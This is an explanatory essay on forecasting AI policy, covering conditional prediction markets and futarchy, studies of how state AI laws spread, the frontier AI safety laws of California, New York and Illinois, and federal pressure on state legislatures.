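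The network reduces how many probabilities forecasters must specify. A complete list of joint probabilities for an incident and ten state laws requires 2,047 separate numbers, because eleven yes/no events can combine in 2,048 ways and the probabilities must add up to 100%. If the states are linked only through the incident, the network needs 21 numbers: one for the incident and two for each state.

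The cost is that any missing arrow is an assumption. If legislators in one state also copy another, a network without that arrow will underestimate the chance of a wave. Arrows cannot form a loop either, which is awkward when governments and labs respond to one another. The usual solution is to give each decision a date, so that a federal bill in 2027 can affect a state law in 2028, which can affect a federal amendment in 2029. (Hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state adopts a law in each successive period, handle timing more directly.)

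A network can represent correlations without representing causes. If its arrows represent causes, a forecaster can calculate the effect of imposing a decision by deleting every arrow that leads into that decision and fixing its outcome. Deleting the arrow from the incident to the federal law produced the 42% in the earlier example.

*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes a prediction market built on a Bayesian network. Traders can bet on one event given another, and the software updates the related probabilities and tracks how much each trader can still afford to lose. In simulations, the software handled eight trades a minute and rejected fewer than 5% of them, as long as the events were not too densely connected. But if a trader bets on a link between two events that the network does not group together, the software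 can only approximate the bet and loses part of the link, so the network's design limits which links traders can fully express.

### Betting on an "if"

Most conditional markets are simpler. A trader buys a contract on S given F. If F doesn't happen, she gets her money back. If F happens, the contract pays a dollar if S also happens and nothing otherwise. She should be willing to pay up to her probability of S given F, in dollars, since she neither gains nor loses if F doesn't happen.

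In *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson builds the same bet by splitting a dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of two events, such as war and a decision to move troops. Exactly one contract will pay the dollar, so the four together are worth a dollar. For the two laws in the original common-cause example, the fair prices would be 14.8 cents for both laws, 7.2 for only the federal law, 37.2 for only the state law and 40.8 for neither. The two contracts that include the federal law cost 22 cents together, and dividing 14.8 by 22 gives a 67% chance that the state law passes if the federal law does.

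Hanson wants organizations to use such prices to make choices. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he traces the proposal to an April 1996 post and says it combines two older ideas, that speculative markets are good at pooling scattered information and that information is valuable mainly when it improves a particular decision. Together, these ideas suggest markets that estimate what will happen under each available option, which he calls decision markets. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded some of the uses he had in mind, such as predicting how much a water purification project would reduce deaths in a region, or how a company's share price would respond if its chief executive left.

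Hanson calls the use of decision markets by governments futarchy. Voters or their representatives would define success, and governments would use markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve it. For example, a legislature might define success as fewer serious AI incidents and adopt a testing law only if traders expected fewer incidents with it than without it. Hanson says he had trouble finding organizations willing to try decision markets, and that trials have begun only in the last few years.

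### Do the prices show what a decision would cause?

A conditional market's price is still a conditional forecast, so a common cause can distort it as a measure of a decision's effect. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post from 2015, describes a hypothetical market on whether the US would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. In the example, Kim Jong Un staying in power makes both her election and an attack more likely. Traders would correctly price an attack at one in three given her election, but part of that risk would come from Kim rather than her.

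The blogger Dynomight adds in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a decision can reveal what the decider is like. Suppose a market estimates the risk of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Traders would consider both the danger of the no-fly zone itself and the chance that a president who ordered one would be inclined to do other dangerous things. Similarly, if traders think an AI lab would pause training only after seeing something alarming, they will expect more accidents if the lab pauses than if it doesn't, even if pausing makes accidents less likely.

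Prices can mislead even if the decision maker promises to follow them, so that no hidden motive can affect the choice. Dynomight gives an example. Traders bet on two coins, and when trading closes, the organizer flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Coin A is slightly the better choice on present information, but a trader should pay more for coin B. She will win if others discover before the close that it always lands heads, and if they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back.

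Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can fix this in every case. If a market refunds every bet when the price is too low, traders' beliefs about what would have happened in those cases never affect their winnings. Two traders can therefore disagree about how good an option is overall and still be willing to pay the same price for it.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran the two-coin market for play money, with a rule that the organizer would reveal coin B's nature a day before the close. Traders bid coin B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, in Manifold's newsletter. The newsletter objects that the setup is artificial, because real traders seldom know the exact odds and key facts about real options are rarely revealed on a set date. The objection about exact odds is fair, but AI policy has many events that reveal information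 on a set date, including elections and committee votes. If a market on the effects of a preemption law in 2027 had opened in the summer of 2026, the midterms would have come between its first prices and any decision.

The newsletter also reports a success, in which Manifold's traders beat a user called Tumbles 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors, using market prices to choose each move. This is very weak evidence for futarchy, since picking moves at random would win such a match half the time.

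### Repairs

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, concedes that the coin prices are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to new information that appears after traders set a price but before somebody decides. To make the price and the decision rest on the same information, he wants organizers to announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand and use the prices from just before it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organizers can hold a new market at each possible time, with waiting as one of the options.

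Good timing does not help if the decider knows something that traders do not. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company that would be better off on average without its chief executive. If the board has private information and fires him only when that is the better choice, conditional prices can wrongly favor keeping him. Hanson calls this a worst case and, after calculating many others, says such reversals are rare. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, so that prices reflect what they know. For AI governance, that would mean inviting a lab's employees or a senator's staff to bet, which insider-trading policies are meant to prevent.

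Randomizing a decision deals with hidden information directly, because a policy adopted on the roll of a die reveals nothing about an incident, a mood or a motive. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best price can reward dishonest forecasts, whereas a random rule can reward honest ones if every option has some chance of being chosen. The rule can still choose the best-looking option most of the time. *Replication Markets* (2020) applied the idea to forecasts of whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Under its simplest rule, each study has a 5% chance of being repeated, and winning bets on the chosen studies pay twenty times as much to make up for bets on the other studies, which pay nothing.

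Legislatures are unlikely to pass laws at random. Hanson suggests a milder version, in which an organization randomly rejects 5% of the proposals it would otherwise adopt. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a proposal. A commenter on his post asked whether the market would have to be conditional on random rejection specifically. It seems so, because if an organization would normally adopt half of all proposals, only about one rejection in 21 would be random. A price conditional on any rejection would mostly reflect proposals that failed for other reasons.

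A forecaster who knows the common cause can instead include it in the question. In the invented example, she would ask for the state law's chance with and without a federal law, both after an incident and after none. The four answers are 64% with a federal law and 80% without one after an incident, and 32% and 40% if there is no incident. Weighting these by the chances of an incident (30%) and of no incident (70%) gives the right comparison, 42% with a federal law and 52% without one. This method only requires extra questions, and it is the most practical fix for most AI governance forecasts. It fails if she overlooks an important common cause, and the number of questions doubles with each cause she adds. With five yes/no causes, she would need 64 forecasts.

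The blogger Scott Alexander proposes a way to avoid listing the causes. In *Mantic Monday*, he imagines that striking oil would help both the economy and the Republicans' chances of winning an election, while economic growth would be three points higher under Democrats with or without oil. A pair of conditional markets would show a Democratic advantage of only 1.4 points, because Republican victories would more often come with oil. He would add a second pair of markets today, on the first pair's prices the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether oil has been struck, so those prices will differ by the full three points, and so will today's forecasts of them.

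The same method would give 42% and 52% for the state law, provided that any incident became public before Congress voted. Alexander acknowledges that the method cannot correct for a cause that traders still do not know about just before the decision. A lab's private test results would often be such a cause.

Hanson and Dynomight disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that conditional prices can mislead when a decision reflects information the prices lack, and Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat them like observational statistics. They differ mainly over how often an organization could arrange the conditions Hanson describes. A company choosing among its own projects might manage it, but Congress almost certainly could not, because it bargains for months in public and in private. Conditional prices on federal AI laws are therefore better read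 as forecasts of what would accompany a law than as estimates of its effects.

Another problem is that traders have little reason to correct prices when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a contract conditional on a federal law costs 50 cents and a trader is sure it is worth 60. She expects a 20% profit if the law passes. If the law has only a 5% chance of passing, her expected return is 1%, less than the 4% that a savings account may pay, according to Manifold's newsletter.

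### Testing conditional forecasts

It is hard to build a track record in conditional forecasting. A forecast of whether the state law will pass if the federal law does can be scored only if the federal law passes. If the federal law has a 22% chance of passing, nearly four in five such forecasts will never be scored. Nobody can score the difference between the state law's chances with and without the federal law, since only one of those conditions will occur.

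The Forecasting Research Institute has tested how useful forecasters expect the answer to a question to be, which is easier to measure. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change it. The results were conditional trees, simplified Bayesian networks in which each branch shows how much an event would raise or lower the final probability. The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how their extinction forecast would change if it did or did not happen.

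The study ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer is expected to change a forecast. A simple version is the average size of the change. In the original common-cause example, the forecast for the state law starts at 52%. Learning whether an incident has happened would move it to 80% or 40%, an average change of 16.8 points. Learning whether the federal law has passed would move it to 67% or 48%, an average change of 6.7 points. Someone forecasting the state law should therefore spend more time estimating the chance of an incident than the chance that Congress passes the federal law.

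The team compared 13 of its questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). Knowing the answer to the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.13% for a platform question on restricting computing power.

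The comparison favored the interview questions, because platform users had not chosen their questions to help predict extinction. The superforecasters also spent no more than a minute on each forecast, and the interviewers did not ask whether the links were causal. More importantly, the results measure how much eight people expected to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. Answers to the 2030 questions will allow a first check. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has put four of the most informative questions to a wider public, each paired with the extinction question.

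Different people may also need different trees. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute found that people worried about AI would learn most from questions about whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the intended goals, while skeptics would learn most from demonstrations of harmful abilities. A tree averaged across a group may therefore not match how any of its members reason.

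A forecaster can check whether her estimates are consistent before the outcomes are known. She can calculate the chance that both laws pass by starting with either one, and the answers should agree. In the common-cause example, starting with the federal law gives 22% × 67%, and starting with the state law gives 52% × 28%. Both are about 15%. If she instead gave the federal law a 40% chance given the state law, the second calculation would give 21%, and her estimates would be inconsistent.

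She can pass that test and still be wrong. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) compared a model's simulated survey answers with real people's. The model predicted a person's answer to one question better when it was given their answer to another, even with the overall share of each answer held fixed, but it still got some combinations of answers wrong. Changing the order of the questions also changed the combinations in ways that average scores could miss. Forecasts of linked AI laws have the same weakness, so a scorer should check the forecast chances that both laws pass, that only one does and that neither does, as well as the chance of each law separately.

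## Does one legislature's AI law make another's more likely?

California, New York and Illinois enacted closely similar laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models between September 2025 and July 2026. Drafters in New York and Illinois worked openly from the earlier texts, so one state's law clearly shaped the content of another's. Forecasters usually want to know whether a law in one state makes another state more likely to pass any such law at all, which is a harder question. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's adoption of a policy changes another's chance of adopting it.

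### Four ways a policy can spread

*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) tested four explanations of how policies spread, using antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000.

- **Learning.** Officials look at what a policy did elsewhere, including whether it survived politically, and adopt it if it seems to have worked.
- **Competition.** Officials consider how their neighbors' rules affect the local economy. A city may hesitate to ban smoking in restaurants if diners can drive ten minutes to a town that allows it. Competition can also favor adoption, when everyone gains from having the same rules.
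- **Imitation.** Officials copy a government they admire without much regard for what the policy did there.
- **Coercion.** A higher level of government pushes a lower one to act, or forbids it to.

All four could apply to AI. A legislator who waits to read the first incident reports filed under California's law is learning, while one who worries about losing data centers to Texas is responding to competition. Companies can also exploit this competition. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes firms that settle where the rules suit them and then press other places to match those rules. This can weaken or strengthen regulation, depending on what the firms want.

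The mechanisms lead to different forecasts. If states learn from each other's results, a law that works badly should make others less likely to pass a similar one. If they imitate, their decisions depend heavily on which state adopted the law first and hardly at all on how well it works.

### How researchers measure diffusion

The standard method is event-history analysis, which *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) applied to state lotteries. It treats each state in each year as a separate case and drops a state from the data after it adopts the policy. The states that could still adopt the policy in a given year are the risk set. Researchers estimate the hazard rate, the chance that a state in the risk set adopts the policy that year.

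The lottery data run from 1964, when New Hampshire became the first state to adopt a lottery, to 1986. States adopted lotteries in only 3% of the about 900 state-years covered. Berry and Berry related adoption to each state's own traits, such as its finances and the timing of elections for governor, and to the number of bordering states that already had a lottery. The table gives their estimates of the yearly chance of adoption for a state with average finances, income and religious makeup.

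| Neighbors with a lottery | Election year | Year after an election |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| 6 | 23.4% | 6.5% |

States were much more likely to adopt a lottery when their neighbors had one, but mainly when politicians already had a reason to act. Lotteries were popular, so governors and legislators liked to adopt them before an election. A state with four lottery neighbors had a 2.2% chance of adopting one in the year after an election, slightly lower than the 2.4% chance for a state with only one such neighbor in an election year.

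Many later studies use a logistic model, which has this form:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

P is the chance that a state adopts the policy this year, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Each x is a trait of the state or a measure of what its peers have done. Each b is a coefficient, estimated from the data, that shows how strongly that trait is related to adoption. (Berry and Berry used a close relative called a probit model.)

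Coefficients are easiest to interpret in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If x has coefficient b, raising x by one multiplies the odds by e^b. In Shipan and Volden's full model, the coefficient for having a bigger city nearby that has already adopted the rule is 0.456, so the bigger city's rule multiplies the odds by e^0.456, or 1.58. A city with a 3% chance of adopting in a given year would rise to 4.7%, and a city with a 50% chance would rise to 61%. The true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1.

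When Shipan and Volden left the other mechanisms out of the model, the same variable appeared to triple a city's chance of adopting. Adding them cut the coefficient by more than half. Much of the apparent imitation of one big city was probably learning from many cities across the state. A study that tests only one mechanism is therefore likely to overestimate that mechanism's effect.

Timing helps tell the mechanisms apart. Imitation should happen quickly or not at all, whereas the evidence for a policy stays relevant for years. When Shipan and Volden used adoptions from two years earlier, the imitation coefficient fell by nearly half, but the learning and competition coefficients fell by less than a quarter. Bigger cities learned more from others than smaller ones did.

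Coercion had the largest effect. State laws that preempted local rules cut the odds of a new local rule by 94%. But the prospect of preemption can temporarily increase local rulemaking. When North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass rules before such a law barred new ones, they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

### What the studies of state AI laws found

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (*Business and Politics*, 2024), Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues applied event-history analysis to state AI legislation. They used NCSL's list of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. They ran two versions of a logistic model, one that dropped a state after its first AI law and one that kept it in, since states can pass more than one.

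States were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. The researchers suggest that lawmakers worried about appearing to support a technology that voters blame for lost jobs. States with larger economies and states under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt them, though the evidence for both was weak (p < 0.10). The governor's party and the legislature's average ideology made no detectable difference.

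The model also included two measures of diffusion. One recorded whether a bordering state had already adopted an AI law, and the other whether an ideologically similar state had. Neither was a significant predictor of adopting laws or proposing bills.

This is weak evidence against diffusion, because the study could easily have missed it. The model had about 15 predictors and at most 27 adoptions, which is fewer than two adoptions per predictor, when a common rule of thumb is about ten. The study also counted every kind of AI law as the same event, including a New Jersey law telling the state's labor commissioner to study AI's effect on economic growth and a Colorado ban on discriminatory insurance algorithms. Legislators might constantly copy chatbot laws from one another without this measure detecting it. Bordering states may also be the wrong peers to count. A state's lottery takes money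 from neighboring states, but AI companies sell the same models nationwide, so Illinois had as much reason to watch California as Indiana.

The inflation result should be treated with similar caution because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. The result therefore depends on only a handful of years, and anything else that changed in those years could explain it.

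Parinandi and colleagues found clearer partisan differences in how individual legislators voted, using over 1,700 votes from 32 roll calls. On bills to protect consumers, a Democrat had a 99.8% predicted chance of voting yes and a Republican 84%. Party made no clear difference on other AI bills, most of which were meant to promote the industry. Most Republicans voted for the consumer bills too, probably because leaders seldom bring a bill to a final vote unless they expect it to pass.

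*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, Brookings Institution, 2026) uses qualitative comparative analysis to study 385 bills. This method looks for combinations of traits shared by states with the same outcome, instead of estimating a separate effect for each trait. States with a young population and a Democratic-leaning electorate tended to introduce many AI bills, as did high-income states with a Democratic governor. Republican-leaning states and states with populations that were both older and poorer introduced few.

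In a later analysis, which supplied some of the pass rates given earlier, Denford and colleagues examined which states pass their bills. Richer and better-educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates, which they attribute to more ambitious proposals and more interest groups fighting over them. States with strong business environments had fewer failures. A forecaster might therefore expect a rich Democratic state to introduce many AI bills without assuming that any given one will pass.

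The results of both methods broadly suggest that money and party matter, but the Brookings work provides no evidence about diffusion because it did not include other states' laws among its conditions. It also gives no margins of error, and its classification of states is sometimes puzzling. For example, the first analysis places Virginia among states with Republican governors for one type of bill and among those with Democratic governors for another.

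The Brookings results make diffusion harder to show. California, New York and Illinois all have both combinations of traits associated with many AI bills. These three young, rich, Democratic states might have passed AI safety laws at about the same time even if their legislators had never read one another's bills.

### From SB 1047 to SB 315

Frontier AI laws, which cover only the most advanced models, began with a failed California bill, SB 1047. Written by state senator Scott Wiener, it applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by cost and size without considering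 whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics for advice.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that group's report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It omits the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, audits and ban on releasing dangerous models.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes the act as using a $100 million cost threshold and aiming to prevent "critical harm". After California enacted SB 53, Governor Hochul used that law's text as her starting point for negotiations. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the legislature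 had also passed an audit requirement, which was dropped during months of talks heavily influenced by industry.

Illinois moved much faster. Legislators announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, both chambers passed it by the end of the month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act.

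| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main financial threshold | $100 million training cost | $500 million yearly revenue | $500 million yearly revenue | $500 million yearly revenue |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
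| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |

The details suggest that the Illinois drafters used both laws. Their 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and their 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives in immediate danger matches California's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) also compares the whistleblower protections to California's and the registration-style disclosures and fees to New York's. If Illinois had decided to regulate AI independently, it would have been very unlikely to arrive at this mixture.

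Neither of the enacted models includes the yearly audit. SB 1047 included it, and the New York bill once had a version of it, so the Illinois drafters may have revived an idea from legislation that failed or was cut back. An event-history model that counts only enacted laws would miss any such influence. Sources disagree about what New York kept. Cooley says the RAISE Act requires no audits, while WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says it requires one when a developer first becomes large enough to be covered. Researchers who compare provisions should use the statutes, since summaries can introduce differences that do not exist.

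Illinois also reserved AI regulation to the state, so its cities can't write their own rules. If Shipan and Volden's result for smoking holds for AI, the Illinois law has made an AI ordinance in Chicago much less likely. It also gives other states a third text to copy.

Illinois legislators modeled their bill on the other two states' laws to further a national standard that they felt Congress had failed to provide, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The three states have about 20% of the US population, but lawmakers estimated that they make up about 40% of the country's AI market. A company that must meet the same requirements in all three has little to gain from behaving differently elsewhere.

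This resembles the cooperative form of competition more than learning. The Illinois Senate voted less than five months after California's law took effect, and New York's was not due to take effect until January 2027, so legislators had almost no results to study. But they could have learned something about the politics from California, where a governor who had vetoed one AI safety bill signed a milder one that leading labs could tolerate.

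A matching law also adds little cost for companies that already have to comply with the first. That may explain why SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, and why the main fight was over its new part, the audits. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards. Legislators kept the audits but delayed them until 2028, after amendments that addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. A forecaster could reasonably give the copied parts of a bill better odds of surviving than the parts its drafters added.

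### Does Europe set the pattern?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's ability to regulate markets far beyond its borders. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several, and other governments may then copy the rules, sometimes at the request of companies that already comply with them. The same reasoning underlies the hope that three states' rules will become a national standard.

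The argument is stronger for some AI rules than for others. A lab trains a model once and sells it around the world, so a requirement about training is hard to confine to Europe. But a company can easily show users in France a label saying that they are talking to a chatbot without showing it to users in Florida.

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and education. In 2023, before the EU had adopted it, Mallinson and colleagues noted that supporters were already promoting it as a model for the world. South Korea's AI law also places extra duties on "high-impact" systems. The most similar US law was Colorado's 2024 act, which has since been rewritten. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes the act as regulating "high-risk AI systems" in decisions about jobs, housing, credit,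 insurance and education. It contrasts this with the frontier laws, which apply to developers based on computing power and revenue.

So far, the frontier approach has spread further among US states than the European one. Three states have nearly identical frontier laws, while Colorado dropped much of its original act before enforcing it. The EU also regulates the most capable general-purpose models, but its computing threshold for the strictest duties is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the 10²⁶ figure before SB 1047 did, so at least this part of the state laws has a federal source.

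In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The delay complicates the Brussels effect, because until the duties apply, other governments have no results to learn from and companies have less reason to change their products. The EU may also have been responding to pressure from European companies, which had asked for a pause, and from the Trump administration, which had attacked EU technology rules as a burden on American firms. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, which might have caused a delay even without foreign pressure.

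Colorado postponed its high-risk AI law in 2025, before the EU postponed its own high-risk rules, but the EU is unlikely to have been following Colorado's example. Both had written broad duties that were hard to put into practice, and both faced companies that wanted more time. Governments may delay laws at similar times because they have similar problems, or pass them at similar times because they have similar politics, without influencing one another.

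### Diffusion or shared causes?

Gilardi (2016) distinguishes diffusion, which is a process, from convergence, in which policies become more alike. Policies can converge without diffusion, and AI laws can do so in at least three ways.

Democratic legislators in several states may want the same law because they share an ideology. Event-history models account for this by including each state's politics and economy along with its peers' adoptions. If shared traits alone explain the similarity, Berry and Berry write, the estimated effect of peers should shrink toward zero once the model includes those traits. In their lottery study, the effect of neighbors remained strong. This method works only for traits that researchers have thought to measure.

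If an advocacy group sends the same model bill to twenty legislatures, the resulting laws will share whole paragraphs even if no legislator has looked at another state's law. Matching text alone therefore doesn't show that one state's law influenced another's. Better evidence is a detail added during one state's bargaining that later appeared in another state's law, since it would not have been in the original draft.

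The same lobbyists may also be lobbying every legislature. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers pursued a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists", and that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. One could conclude that the companies, rather than California, caused the Illinois law.

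The two explanations are hard to separate because the companies' position depended partly on what California had done. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but once SB 53 became law, lobbying for matching laws in other states was a way to avoid fifty different ones. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 too, the companies would probably have had less reason to support a bill in Illinois, and legislators would have had no enacted text to offer as a standard. If so, lobbying was one of the ways California's law influenced Illinois, and a statistical model that controlled for lobbying would leave out part of that influence.

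The audits are evidence that the lobbyists did not simply dictate the result. Illinois legislators kept them even though Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which represents startups and small AI companies, complained that such changes could undermine the shared standard.

The evidence is very strong that California's law changed the content of the New York and Illinois laws, but moderate that it made those laws more likely. New York's legislature had passed its own, stricter bill three months before California acted, so California's main effect there may have been to weaken a law that was already coming. Illinois provides better evidence of diffusion, because its bill appeared only after the other two had become law and its supporters presented it as the next step toward a national standard.

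A rough forecast can start from the hazard rate. Two of the 50 states adopted a frontier law in 2025, and Illinois was the first of the remaining 48 to adopt one in 2026. If no other state followed before the end of that year, there were three adoptions in 98 state-years, or 3.1% per state per year, about the same rate as for lotteries. If each of the remaining 47 states independently had that chance of adopting, the chance of at least one new frontier law in 2027 would be 77%. As in the earlier ten-state example, links between the states probably make the true figure somewhat lower.

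Rich, Democratic-leaning states should get a higher probability than the 3.1% average, and a forecaster who believes in diffusion could raise the odds further for those that look to California or New York as leaders. Applying the smoking study's multiplier of 1.58 would turn 3.1% into 4.8%, though AI laws may not spread as smoking bans did. The election calendar may matter more. If frontier laws, like lotteries, are popular measures that governors like to sign before an election, 2027 will be a slower year, because only a few states elect governors then.

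## How do federal and state decisions on AI push against each other?

In 2025 and 2026, President Trump and his allies in Congress repeatedly tried to override state AI laws or discourage new ones. By late November 2026, none of these attempts had produced a statute. Some states gave way anyway, while others passed the kind of laws the president opposed.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill. The tally overstated the opposition to preemption, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. A forecaster should have concluded only that this text could not pass in that bill. Supporters next tried to put preemption in the annual defense bill, but MeriTalk reports that the version released in December left it out after strong resistance from both parties. Trump signed his executive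 order within days.

The order was partly a substitute for the statute Congress had not passed. According to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, an earlier draft copied its broadband funding restrictions from the moratorium proposal. Forecasters should therefore have raised their estimates of the chance of executive action after each failure in Congress. But as Colorado representative Brianna Titone said in KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025), "an executive order is not law." Trump could not repeal state laws himself, so he had to rely on money, persuasion and lawsuits.

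### Broadband money in Virginia

Money mattered most in Virginia, where Democrats control the legislature. In early 2026, Delegate Cliff Hayes, who chairs the House technology committee, required that AI bills not conflict with the state's data protection law, cost money the budget did not provide, or endanger federal broadband funds (Cardinal News, *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly*, 2026). His committee postponed bills on chatbots and on insurers' use of AI until 2027, and Hayes turned his own bill, which would have certified trusted AI providers, into a study. He said $1.48 billion was at stake (Radio IQ, *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia*, 2026).

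The $1.48 billion figure is probably much too high, because it is about Virginia's whole allocation and the order covered only money left over after a state has paid for its internet connections. Hayes had mentioned $300 million in an interview that WHRO (2026) reported in February, and over $800 million in committee. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for identifying "onerous" state laws. Virginia's legislators therefore had to guess which bills would trigger the penalty and how large it would be.

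Federal pressure on one state also affected another. Virginia Delegate Michelle Maldonado thought her bill on children and chatbots was probably safe because Trump's order let states regulate child safety. Then the White House opposed a Utah bill that also protected children. Maldonado cited the White House's warning to Utah when explaining her colleagues' caution, according to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026).

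Lawmakers' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Hayes told VPM News that many of the bills were also premature and technically unsound. State senator Saddam Salim said in February that the funding concerns were real, but in an interview published in May he called the order a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly. Some of them may have used the threat to justify what they already preferred to do. The 2027 session will be a partial test, because Hayes has promised new rules on chatbots for young people. If he proposes them while the money is still at risk, the threat was probably not the main obstacle.

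### Persuasion in Republican states

In Republican states, White House officials contacted lawmakers directly. The White House's one-sentence memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated 12 February, calls the bill "unfixable" without naming any provision. The bill, by Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have made the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. This failure was surprising because Utah passed eight of nine AI bills in the Virginia Commonwealth University data, and the memo is the most likely explanation.

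Other Republican bills stalled or were narrowed. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) reports that Florida's Senate passed an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, but the House speaker refused to bring it up and said he shared the White House's view. In Tennessee, state senator Ken Yager told a committee that he had amended his bill at the White House's suggestion, after a phone call that morning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his bill and one in Nebraska had mirrored the California and New York laws on advanced models, but that both bills were amended to focus on chatbots.

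A forecaster should have expected the White House to change what these bills covered as well as defeat some of them. This fits the national figures for the first half of 2026, when the number of AI laws fell only slightly but chatbot laws multiplied. Federal pressure probably does not explain the whole shift, since stories of chatbots harming children had worried legislators in both parties.

The pressure also provoked opposition. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge; State Republicans Push Back* (2026) describes a March letter in which more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states urged Trump to ease the pressure. In June, Fiefia unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, and he plans to bring his bill back in 2027. One primary is weak evidence, because voters care about many other things. Still, Republican sponsors have now seen a colleague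 defy the White House and win, so another such memo may be less effective.

### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, was the only state law that Trump's order named. A week after the order, Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that the state was going ahead with its law. Five months later, the legislature repealed it.

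The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes the law's main requirements as transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless the litigation delays it.

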